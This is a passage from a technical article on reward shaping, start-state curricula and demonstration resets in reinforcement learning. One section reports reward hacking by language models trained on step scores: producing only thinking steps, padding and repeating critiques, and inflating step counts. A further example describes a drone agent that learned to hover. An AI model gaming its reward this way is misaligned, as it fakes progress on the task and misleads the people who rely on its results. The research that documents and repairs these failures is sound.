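The proof also suggests a good potential, which is to set $\Phi(s)$ to the optimal value of $s$. Every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero. The best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows the optimal values before training, but a rough estimate of them is a natural choice.

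### The sense in which the rule is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any shaping reward without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to the lack of this form.

The undiscounted case shows why. Suppose the bonuses around a 10-step loop add up to 20, in a task where each step of the loop has a reward of −1 and the agent may stop at any time. Without the bonuses, the agent should stop immediately, and with them it should circle for as long as it can. If the bonuses around a loop add up to a negative number, they can make the loop not worth taking in a task where it otherwise would be. Only bonuses that add up to zero around every loop avoid both problems. Such bonuses always come from a potential, which can be found by giving one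 reference state a potential of zero and every other state a potential equal to the total bonus along a route to it from the reference state. All routes to a state give the same total because each one, combined with the same route back, forms a loop whose bonuses add up to zero.

This converse applies when the designer knows nothing about the task. In a particular task, many other changes to the reward are harmless. An extra penalty for throwing the ring across the room is not potential-based, but it cannot change the optimal policy of a robot arm that had no reason to throw the ring anyway. Doubling every reward is also harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But to know that a change belongs to this larger set,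 the designer has to know something about which policies are optimal, which the potential-based rule does not require and which the agent is usually being trained to find out.

### What happens at the end of an episode

After the intermediate potentials cancel, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains at the end of the episode. If episodes can end in different states, this term can add more reward to some endings than to others. For example, in the ring task from the first section, the arm must lift the ring to get it onto the peg, so a designer might set the potential to 3 when the arm holds the ring high above the table and to 0 when the ring is down. The episode ends when the ring reaches the bottom of the peg, which earns a reward of 1, or when time runs out. In this example, there is no discounting and the ring starts on the table.

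An arm that lifts the ring and threads it onto the peg gains 3 on the way up, loses 3 on the way down and earns the reward of 1, so its total is 1. An arm that lifts the ring and holds it there until time runs out ends with 3. The shaped reward makes the second policy better, even though every bonus followed the formula.

The remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. With this rule, the arm that holds the ring up until time runs out loses 3 on its last step and finishes with 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to work by Grześ from 2017 and stress that it also applies to episodes cut short by a time limit. Without discounting, any value shared by all final states would work, but with discounting, a nonzero value $c$ would contribute $\gamma^T c$, which depends on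 how long the episode lasted.

Shaping rewards that follow the rule, including the zero at the end, do not help some learning methods. The policy-gradient method in the first section compares each episode's return with the average return from the same start. The shaping reward adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every one of those returns, so subtracting the average removes it, and an arm that always fails still gets no learning signal. If the designer drops the zero, a failed attempt that ends closer to the goal scores higher than one that ends farther away. This gives the arm a signal, but the guarantee no longer holds. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards for individual steps, as Q-learning does.

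### How much faster agents learned

Ng, Harada and Russell tested the rule on a square grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Each step cost 1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. A move towards the goal therefore makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average. This gave them an estimate of the optimal values,

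$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{d(s)}{0.8},$$

where $d(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to the goal if every move succeeds.

Away from the edges of the grid, a move towards the goal has a reward of −1 and raises the potential by 1 on average, so its expected shaped reward is 0. A move away from the goal has an expected shaped reward of −2. Halving the potential changes these expected rewards to −0.5 and −1.5. Without shaping, both moves have a reward of −1, and the agent can tell them apart only after information has travelled back from the goal. In the experiments, agents learned faster with either the full or the halved potential than without shaping, so the estimate of the optimal values didn't have to be exact.

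A second experiment added four numbered flags that the agent had to pick up in order on its way to the goal. Here they used a cruder potential that ignored the agent's position and counted only flags:

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is an estimate of the steps the task takes. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. The soccer player's reward for touching the ball was also a payment for reaching a subgoal, but the agent could collect it repeatedly. The agent on the grid cannot, because the state records which flags it already has, and it never loses one. Shaping again sped up learning, and the experiment also included a more finely tuned potential.

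Most of the evidence comes from problems of about this size. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid locomotion, Jeon and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier tests of potential-based shaping mostly used grid worlds and other low-dimensional systems, while roboticists have mainly used ordinary shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

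In Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different initial Q-values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two learners. One starts from the values $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward, and the other starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ without it. If both go through the same experiences, they make the same updates to their Q-values.

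To see why, write $Q'$ for the values of the unshaped learner, so that $Q' = Q + \Phi$ at the start. The shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

Combining each potential with the value for the same state gives

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a),$$

which is the error of the unshaped learner. Both therefore change by the same amount, $Q' = Q + \Phi$ still holds after the update, and the argument repeats at the next step. The two also choose their actions in the same way, because nearly all exploration rules depend only on the differences between the values in a state, and the potential is the same for every action there.

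A potential-based reward gives the learner a head start that fades as experience replaces the initial values, whereas the bicycle agent collected its bonus on every lap. The equivalence also means that anyone who keeps the values in a table, as Asada and colleagues did for their soccer robot, can use the potential as the initial values and leave the reward unchanged. Setting initial values state by state is hard with a neural network, so the shaping reward is still useful there.

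Wiewiora uses the result to warn that initial values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal. The search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the initial values are lower than the true values, but only polynomial time if they are higher and actions have predictable effects. When the values are too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so the untried ones look better and the agent tries everything. When the values are too low, the agent may settle for the first thing that worked at all. A potential that sets state values too low therefore risks very slow learning, even though the optimal policy is unchanged.

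Müller and Kudenko show that the speed-up can depend heavily on the agent's initial values. They gave a Q-learning agent the ideal potential, equal to the exact optimal values, on a 25-by-25 grid where only reaching the goal was rewarded. When all the initial values were 0, the agent quickly learned a good route, though its performance took longer to stabilise. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not learned a good route after 100,000 steps. The best actions had a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Every action turns out worse than an initial value of 1 predicts, so the agent has to keep trying each in turn. With initial values of −1, it may keep repeating whichever poor action it tried first.

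They derived a simple condition from this. If all the values start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first try of an action raises its value only if

$$R + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the initial values are 0 and the potentials lie between 0 and 1. The bonus $F$ would have to exceed 1 to make a step's total reward positive, which is impossible, so even a step straight towards the goal looks like a mistake at first. The scale of the task's own reward therefore matters as much as the potential.

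They fix this by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, a constant of −20 adds $(0.95 - 1)\times(-20) = 1$ to each ordinary step, which cancels the step penalty. But the potential must still be zero at the end of the episode, so the last step, from a large negative potential up to zero, brings a large bonus. The agent gets this bonus wherever the episode ends, including the cell it occupies when time runs out. In their grid experiment with a penalty per step, some runs learned the route very quickly. Others kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and did not learn the route within 250,000 steps. The optimal policy was the same in all of these runs.

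The choice of constant also mattered for neural-network agents in two standard control problems. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the potential was higher the straighter the pole stood. Agents learned faster and better than without shaping when the constant bonus per step was zero or negative, and failed almost completely when it was positive. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the potential was its speed. Only two of the constants that Müller and Kudenko tried produced agents that reliably reached the top.

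A badly chosen potential can also mislead the agent about where to look. If the potential is the negative distance from the ring to the bottom of the peg, the optimal policy still lifts the ring over the top. But at first, the agent's values are highest when the ring lies on the table against the side of the peg, and it has to learn from experience that this position doesn't bring it closer to the goal. Asada and colleagues had feared such a trap for their soccer robot, and a plain distance reward did hinder a robot arm that Florensa and colleagues trained to insert a key. In theory, the potential-based rule makes such a trap temporary, but it doesn't limit how long the agent may take to escape.

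### Step scores in language-model training

Researchers face a similar choice of rewards when they train language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes out its solution in steps, and the natural reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. To give more frequent feedback, researchers train a second model, a *process reward model*, to score each step, and then add up the scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

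In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced such a failure to summing step scores. They trained a process reward model on steps that people had marked as correct or incorrect, and used its scores to train three versions of the Qwen language model. The standard method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. In one example from their training, the problem asked for the result of rotating one complex number around another. The model spent three steps thinking about the approach and six on the solution, four of which were wrong.

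| Step | Score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit under the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
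| 9, solution (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The individual scores are reasonable, since every wrong step has a negative score. But they add up to 2.54 even though the answer is wrong, and the model would have earned more, 2.71, by stopping after the third step. Training on the summed scores makes the thinking steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, so the model learned to write only thinking steps and never solve the problem.

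Scoring a model for each good step has the same flaw as the bicycle's bonus for heading the right way. The model keeps the score whatever happens next and can earn another by adding a step that looks good. Under the potential-based rule, a step would earn only the change in an estimate of how promising the solution is. A step that left the estimate unchanged would earn nothing (ignoring discounting), and the bonuses would cancel by the end.

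Cheng and colleagues chose a different repair and judged a response by its worst step. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so padding earns nothing. To fit this into existing training software, they multiplied each score $r_i$ by a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

and then added up the results as before. Low scores receive large weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step receives all the weight and the sum becomes the minimum. The last column of the table uses $T = 1$. All nine steps now have negative credit, so the whole response becomes less likely, and the first wrong step has the lowest credit of all.

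Training collapsed almost from the beginning when the scores were summed. With the repair, models reached about the same accuracy as models trained on correct final answers, in 30% of the training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which combined the repaired scores with a share of about 10% of rewards for correct answers, averaged 53.3% over five mathematics benchmarks.

Some failures persisted after the repair or came from other parts of the set-up. Some models wrote their whole response as a single step or with no steps, which Cheng and colleagues countered partly by changing the baseline they subtracted from the scores. Training could also collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, highly repetitive responses as correct. Judging by the worst step lacks the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping has. It changes what the model is trained to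 maximise, and its success depends on how well the scores identify bad steps.

Repetition also raised the reward in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a language model to write critiques and judge responses. Part of the reward measured how closely its critiques matched those of human reviewers. The first measure was *recall*, the share of the human points that the model also made, and the model learned to write a huge number of critiques to try to cover them all. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises unmatched points. Late in training, the model began to write the same critique over and over, which raised the reward for its critiques while the reward for its final judgements declined. The researchers then instructed the model that compared its critiques with the human ones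 to check for repeated arguments first.

Averaging the scores doesn't remove the incentive to pad either. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward of

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 if the process reward model accepts the solution as a whole. A rejected solution with three correct steps out of four earns 0.30. If the model adds six trivial but correct steps, nine out of ten are correct and the reward rises to 0.36, though the solution is no better. They observed such "step inflation" in training, where models split their work into needless sub-steps, and also the opposite, where models wrote too few steps.

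Their most successful reward dropped the step scores. The process reward model still checked each step and explained its judgement, but only its final verdict counted towards the policy's reward. The response also had to follow the required format, with a single answer and nothing after it, to earn the reward. A model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% when training rewarded it for matching the known answers.

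## A robot arm that learns from the goal outward

The designers of the soccer robot and the Rubik's Cube solvers could tell in advance which starts were easy. The ring-and-peg task has no such obvious measure of difficulty, because a ring beside the peg is close to its target but still needs many moves to get onto it. Florensa and colleagues therefore ignored distance and chose starts by how often the agent succeeded from them.

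### Three assumptions

The first two assumptions are that the robot can be reset to any state and that one example of the finished task is available. The designer doesn't have to describe every state that counts as success or show how to reach one.

The third assumption is that random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. In probability theory, states that can all be reached from one another in this way belong to the same *communicating class*. The assumption is reasonable for the ring, because the arm can slide it off the peg as well as onto it. It fails if the arm can drop an object where it cannot pick it up again.

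Strictly, the assumption only requires a nonzero probability of getting from one state to another. In practice the method needs a higher probability, because a starting state that random actions reach once in a billion attempts will never turn up in training.

### One round of training

The program keeps a list of starts, which at first contains only the goal state. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a state from the list, puts the robot there and makes it take 50 random actions, adding every state along the way to the list. It repeats this until the list has 10,000 states, so later walks can set out from places that earlier walks found. It then draws 200 of these states at random.
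2. It adds 100 starts from a store of those that were useful in earlier rounds.
3. It trains the policy on episodes from these 300 starts. Florensa and colleagues used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Each round made five updates, with 50,000 time steps of experience for each.
4. It estimates the success rate from each start, using the episodes it has just trained on, and keeps the starts with a rate between 10% and 90%. These go into the store and become the list for the next round.

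Random actions are a better way to find starting states near the goal than random changes to the state itself. A small change to each of the arm's seven joint angles can move the hand a long way and leave it inside the peg. Taking random actions in the simulator produces only physically possible states, and nearness is then measured in actions rather than centimetres.

The 10% and 90% limits follow from how policy gradients work. An agent learns nothing from a start where it always fails or always succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its return is either 0 or 1, with a variance of $p(1-p)$. This variance is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1%.

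The program applies these limits only roughly. Florensa mentions at least three attempts from most starts. With exactly three attempts, the estimated success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the program keeps a start if the agent both succeeded and failed there. The probability of that is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p),$$

or 75% for a start with a true success rate of 50%, 27% for one at 10% or 90%, and 3% for one at 1%. The program therefore discards a quarter of the best starts by bad luck. More attempts would give better estimates, but they would also use up experience, and Florensa and colleagues found the rough version good enough.

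The old starts in step 2 guard against forgetting. A neural network that practises only at the edge of what it can do may get worse at the last part of the task, which it must complete to succeed from every other start.

### Four simulated tasks

Two of the tasks were mazes. In one, a moving point had to get within 30 cm of the end of a G-shaped maze. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk to within 50 cm of the end of a U-shaped maze, so it had to learn to coordinate its legs as well as find the way.

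The other two tasks used the seven-jointed arm. In one, it had to bring the ring to within 3 cm of the bottom of a 15 cm peg, starting from any possible pose with the ring's centre up to 40 cm from that point. In the other, it had to insert a key into a lock at the right angle, turn it 90 degrees clockwise, push it further in and turn it 90 degrees back. In all four tasks the only reward was for finishing, though a discount factor of 0.998 made faster success worth slightly more.

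Florensa and colleagues compared the curriculum with training on starts drawn uniformly from the whole range. They used the same learning algorithm, TRPO, for both and ran each method with five random seeds. With uniform starts, the arm succeeded from about 10% of test starts in the ring task and 2% in the key task, all of them very close to the goal. With the curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant starts in both tasks.

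Uniform starts did better in the mazes, but the four-legged robot still learned considerably more slowly with them than with the curriculum. Results for the moving point varied widely between seeds, and some of its policies only worked from one side of the goal. Early in training, a batch has very few successful episodes, and by chance they may all start on the same side. If they all start on the left, the update makes moving right more likely everywhere, even to the right of the goal, where the point should move left. Starts that surround the goal make a one-sided batch less likely.

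The arm's failure with uniform starts is a little surprising, because many of those starts were easy. Of the 39,530 ring starts that Florensa and colleagues used for testing, 5,660 (14%) had the ring already on the peg, and in 22% of the key starts the key was somewhere inside the lock. For the Rubik's Cube, a good supply of easy examples was enough even without a staged curriculum. But DeepCubeA had 10 billion examples, while each of the arm's updates used 50,000 time steps, which is only about 100 failed attempts of 500 steps each. With so little experience per update, it matters a lot where each attempt begins. If the uniform training starts had the same proportions as the test starts, about 14 attempts per update began with the ring on the peg, and few of the others were at the edge of what the arm could do.

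### Does the success band help?

To separate the effect of the 10–90% band from that of moving outwards, Florensa and colleagues also ran the method without step 4, so that new random walks began from all the previous starts. This version still did better than uniform starts, but it learned more slowly than the version with the band. In both arm tasks, walks from starts inside the band also produced a larger share of new starts inside the band.

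They then estimated how much better a perfect choice of starts would be. In each round, an "oracle" version drew states from the whole point maze, tested the policy from each and trained only on those inside the band. It learned faster than the ordinary method and ended with a better policy. But the tests took orders of magnitude more experience than the training itself, so the oracle was feasible only in the simplest task. The ordinary method avoids these tests by assuming that good starts lie near the previous round's good starts, and loses some performance as a result.

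Another way to find starts is to train a second policy to propose them. In asymmetric self-play, a method by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a policy called Alice moves away from the goal and stops, and a policy called Bob has to get back. If Alice takes time $t_A$ and Bob takes $t_B$, Alice's reward is

$$\max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

which is highest at the nearest place from which Bob cannot return. In the point maze, Alice tended to settle on one small area. Once Bob could return from there faster than Alice had arrived, Alice's reward was zero, and so was the reward for most of the other things Alice tried. The method for solving a sparse-reward problem had created another one. It learned faster than uniform starts at first, but then got stuck.

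### Adding a distance penalty

The reverse curriculum can be combined with extra rewards. Florensa and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for the distance to the goal state and otherwise training the arm as before. The penalty made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened the results on the key task.

Their explanation is that the agent doesn't need the penalty near the goal, because it already succeeds often enough there to learn from the sparse reward. Farther away, the penalty is misleading because a shorter distance doesn't mean that the arm is closer to finishing. It pulls the policy towards a position from which every small change looks worse.

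The movements the two tasks require probably explain why only the key task suffered. A key that starts outside the lock has to make a quarter-turn away from its final angle before it can go all the way in, so the correct movement increases the penalty for a while. A ring that starts above the peg can get closer to its target all the way down, and only a ring that starts low beside the peg has to move away first.

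This experiment tests whether a simple distance penalty improves a reverse curriculum. It doesn't compare the curriculum with a better-designed shaped reward or with potential-based shaping.

### Where the test starts came from

Drawing the arm's starts uniformly is hard because most random combinations of joint angles put some part of the arm inside the table or the lock. Florensa and colleagues therefore built the test set with their own walking procedure, starting from the goal and using much longer walks. They saved 39,530 states for the ring and 544,575 for the key, and measured success on samples of these states.

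Every test therefore started from a state that random actions can reach from the goal, so the tests could not reveal a failure of the third assumption. Because the collections contain more of the states that random walks visit often, a pose that the arm can take but seldom reaches by chance, such as one with the elbow folded to the other side, may be missing or have very little effect on the results. The arm was also always at rest when each test began. The results show that the policy had learned far more than the uniform baseline, but not how well it would perform from a pose left by a previous job or with the arm already moving.

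### What a mismatch costs an imperfect policy

An optimal policy for one start-state distribution is also optimal for another that covers the same states. The arm's learned policy was not optimal, and an imperfect policy's performance also depends on how often training starts from each state. Kakade and Langford's 2002 bound quantifies this effect.

For a policy $\pi$, let $g(s)$ be the most that the expected return from state $s$ could rise if the agent changed one action there and then went back to following $\pi$. An optimal policy has $g(s) = 0$ everywhere. Let $d_{\text{train}}(s)$ be the share of training time that $\pi$ spends in $s$, and $d^*(s)$ the share that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ spends there on the real task, with later steps discounted in both. If the average of $g$ over training is $\varepsilon$, then

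$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^*(s)\,g(s) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d_{\text{train}}(s)}.$$

The first inequality comes from following the optimal policy along its path. At each state, the optimal policy's action gains at most $g(s)$ over what $\pi$ would have earned from there, and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second inequality replaces the time the optimal policy spends in each state with the time spent there in training, multiplied by the largest ratio between the two.

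Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the discounted number of steps is 10, and a good policy spends 20% of its time lining up the ring above the peg. The trained policy loses 0.3 with each action while lining up the ring but is perfect everywhere else. Its loss on the real task is then up to $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which is most of the reward of 1.

If training also spends 20% of its time on lining up, the average flaw is $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, large enough to notice and correct. If training spends only 0.2% of its time there, the same flaw averages 0.0006, and training looks almost finished. An average flaw of 0.0006 would limit the loss to 0.006 if training divided its time as the good policy does, but the good policy spends 100 times as large a share of its time on lining up, which raises the limit to 0.6.

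Nobody knows before training where a good policy will spend its time. Kakade and Langford suggested a more uniform starting distribution, which avoids an infinite ratio but may still leave a very large one. If training is spread evenly over a million states and a good policy spends 1% of its time in one of them, the ratio for that state is 10,000. A reverse curriculum concentrates on states from which the agent can sometimes finish, but it also spreads from the goal in every direction. Florensa and colleagues acknowledge that much of this practice is in the wrong place if all the real starts lie far away on one side, and they suggest steering the expansion towards those starts.

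### Tasks that don't run backwards

A random walk from the goal finds states that the robot can reach from the goal, but the curriculum needs states from which the robot can reach the goal. The two sets are much the same for a ring on a peg, but they can be very different for a moving vehicle. If the task is to drive through a certain point at a certain speed, random actions from the goal carry the car past the point, while the useful starts are before it. For a drone, random thrusts soon lead to a tumble or a crash, so even a short walk from an easy start can end in a state from which the drone can't reach the goal.

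Ivanovic, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *BaRC*, replaced the random walk with a calculation of backward reachable sets. The *backward reachable set* of a goal contains every state from which some sequence of controls brings the system to the goal within a short time $T$. One such sequence is enough, so the set includes states from which random actions would almost never succeed. The calculation requires equations for how the system moves, which Florensa and colleagues did not need.

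The equations can be approximate, because the program uses them only to choose starts and trains the policy in the full simulator. Ivanovic and colleagues computed the set by solving a partial differential equation. This becomes impractical with more than about five variables, so they split each system into overlapping parts of one or two variables each. BaRC then trains on a mixture of new starts from the set and older ones. When the policy succeeds from a large enough fraction of these starts, the program calculates the next set by working outwards from the starts the policy has mastered.

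In the first experiment, a simulated car started at rest from one of 100 places behind a target point and had to reach that point with the right speed and heading. BaRC reached a success rate of over 95% within 30 rounds in all five runs. The random-walk curriculum of Florensa and colleagues levelled off between 20% and 40%. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the learning algorithm both methods use, achieved almost nothing without a curriculum.

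The second task was to fly a simulated drone through obstacles to one corner of its space. Reaching the corner earned 1,000 points. Each thrust carried a small penalty, and a collision ended the flight with a penalty. In ten experiments, BaRC learned to reach the goal every time within four to eight rounds. The random-walk curriculum never learned to fly without crashing. PPO on its own learned to hover in place, which avoids the collision penalty. When Ivanovic and colleagues added a penalty for the squared distance to the goal, PPO hovered slightly nearer to the goal, beneath an obstacle.

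Each round of BaRC took two to three times as long as a round of ordinary PPO because of the extra calculations, but BaRC was still well ahead after the same computing time. The main experiments gave BaRC an advantage because it chose starting points using the simulator's own equations. Ivanovic and colleagues also tested it with inaccurate equations and report similar performance.

Backward reachability can also waste effort on states that the drone could reach the goal from but would never get into from its real start. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest calculating forwards from the real start as well, which would identify the states on a possible route from start to goal.

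### Holding a ball, and the comparison with hindsight

Robot researchers were still testing random walks from the goal in 2026. In *Combining Constrained Sampling and Reinforcement Learning for Manipulation*, Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move an object from any stable position to any other. In one task, a robot arm had to move a ball and hold it, if necessary between two parts of the arm. If the arm takes random actions while holding the ball this way, it will often drop it.

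The researchers generated starts by solving equations for contact, friction and balance, which gave positions where the ball stays put but not the movements needed to reach those positions. For each episode, they picked a random start and a random goal from this collection, then began at the stored position closest to a point partway between the two. That point was near the goal early in training and moved away from it on a fixed schedule.

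On the ball-holding task, this method succeeded 93% of the time, averaged over five runs. Starts from random walks led to 27% success, and starts drawn independently from the collection led to 53%. In a simpler task, where a movable sphere pushed a ball around, random walks did slightly better than this method, at 98.8% against 97.2%, although Toussaint and colleagues write that their method did better in both tasks. Their version of the reverse curriculum lengthened the walks over time but did not select starts by success rate, so it resembles the weaker variant from 2017 more than the full method.

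The same experiments allow a comparison with hindsight relabelling, which reuses failed attempts as successes at other goals. On the ball-holding task, the average success rates were:

| | Independent starts | Starts moved outwards from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Without relabelling | 32% | 81% |
| With relabelling | 53% | 93% |

Moving the starts helped more than relabelling, and combining the two worked best. The results for independent starts varied widely between runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. In the simpler task, relabelling made almost no difference once the starts moved outwards.

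Toussaint and colleagues also compared their ordinary reward with a sparser one. With starts moved outwards from the goal, the arm held the ball about 93% of the time under either reward. When they generated the starts by dropping the ball at random, still moving them outwards on a schedule, the arm succeeded 29% of the time with the ordinary reward and 2% with the sparser one. The ordinary reward therefore helped only when the starts came from random drops.

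### A million simulations at once

Faster simulators have revived the question of whether the order of starts matters. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that a curriculum is unnecessary if training has enough variety and computing power. Their program prepares four kinds of start, with the gripper away from the object, beside it, holding it in the air, or touching it near its final position. To find the near-goal positions, the program puts the object in its final position and dislodges it with small random forces, much as a reverse curriculum would. Training draws uniformly from all four kinds throughout. The reward still includes terms for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to the goal, so the method relies on both easy starts and shaping.

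Zhang, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Data Diet*, removed the distance terms and tested whether uniform draws were still enough. Their reward was 100 for a finished assembly, with small penalties for unsafe or jerky movement. They prepared 32,768 starts in advance and recorded the last 100 results from each. Their sampler favours starts with a middling success rate $p$. With the settings for robot arms, the probability of choosing a start is roughly proportional to

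$$\left[p(1-p)\right]^{1/4}.$$

A small constant keeps this above zero, so a start from which the robot has always failed is still about a seventh as likely to be chosen as one with a 50% success rate. This replaces the sharp limits used in 2017 with a mild preference. Practice shifts to harder starts as the robot masters the easy ones, although the method isn't explicitly designed to spread the starts outwards.

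The benefit depended on the task. A robot arm had to screw a nut onto a bolt, which takes about six and a half turns. With about a million simulations running in parallel, it succeeded 70% of the time when the new sampler chose the starting states and 6% when they were drawn uniformly, averaged over three runs. When the task was inserting a rod into a hole, the sampler succeeded with about 32,000 parallel simulations, while uniform draws failed completely. With about 260,000, both reached 98%. More computing power can therefore make up for a poor choice of starts in an easy task, but even a million simulations did not do so for the nut.

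Easy starts were essential even with the better sampler. When Zhang and colleagues removed the near-goal starts from the rod task, the success rate was zero in all three runs. A sampler cannot favour starts of medium difficulty if the robot fails from every start. Removing the starts in which the robot had not yet fetched the rod barely changed its success rate from the other kinds of start.

They also transferred three of the skills to a real arm, after training camera-based policies to imitate the simulated ones. The real arm meshed a gear in 47 of 50 attempts, inserted the rod in 30 of 49 and screwed on the nut in 18 of 48. In simulation, the same camera-based policies had succeeded 96%, 93% and 89% of the time.

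A reverse curriculum cannot make up for a reward that hardly distinguishes progress from failure. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) describes training a simulated arm to pick up a cube. The reward was a model's score for how well camera images matched a written description, and the starts moved farther from the goal, through five levels, whenever the arm succeeded reliably. With one description of the finished task, the score stayed nearly flat for most of an attempt, and the arm never learned to succeed from random starts. The other training settings were unchanged when the researchers used separate descriptions for approaching, aligning and grasping. The arm then succeeded 94% of the time when a fixed rule chose the current description, and about 98% when a small trained network chose it.

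## Atari and Pommerman agents started along a demonstration

Random walks from the goal work only if the task is reversible, and in many games progress is permanent. In the game Pommerman, for example, bombs destroy walls and eliminate players, so no series of moves leads from a won game back to its start.

Random walks can also fail when every move is reversible. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, tried them in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions. From one step away, a randomly moving agent reached the goal 34% of the time on one level and 27% on another, which made those walks useless for generating harder starts.

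A recorded demonstration avoids both problems. Every state in it lies on a route from the real start to the goal, and a state's position in the recording shows roughly how much of the task remains. Training can begin near the end of the recording and move the starting point back towards the beginning. This still requires resets, but the moves no longer have to be reversible.

### One recording of Montezuma's Revenge

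In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of five small probabilities, so random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, an agent with an exploration bonus averaged about 3,700 points in 2016, and later significant improvements came only from demonstrations or access to the emulator's internal state.

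For *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) recorded one game of about 15 minutes. They were novices, so they used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Their score of 71,500 was still less than a tenth of what expert players achieve without such tools.

They ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel and kept a *reset point*, a moment in the recording that was initially near its end. Each episode went as follows:

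1. The program picks a moment at or just before the reset point and puts the game into the state recorded there.
2. It feeds the preceding stretch of the recording through the agent's network, which has a memory, so that the network has the right recent history. The agent does not train on this stretch.
3. The agent plays on, and PPO trains it on the game's own score. It gets no reward for copying the recorded actions.
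4. The program compares the agent's score with what the demonstrators scored from the same moment onwards.

Each time the agent equalled or beat the demonstrators in at least 20% of episodes, the reset point moved a little earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning of the game.

A reverse curriculum depends on the agent having mastered the later steps. A threshold of 20% is a stricter test of this than it may seem, because it applies to the whole rest of the game. If the rest of the game contains 100 moments at which a mistake would ruin the score, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time must get each one right about 98.4% of the time.

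The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes of play, beating the demonstration partly by collecting more diamonds. The best earlier result that Salimans and Chen list is 41,098, from an agent that learned by watching YouTube videos, though the methods differ in how much randomness they add to the agent's actions. Training ran for two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames, or 26 years of play at 60 frames a second.

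The score shows that the method can work on this game, but the run took too many resources to repeat often enough to measure how reliable the method was. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the blog post that announced the result, mentions that some runs failed to converge. The page for the released code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, adds that the successful run had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through.

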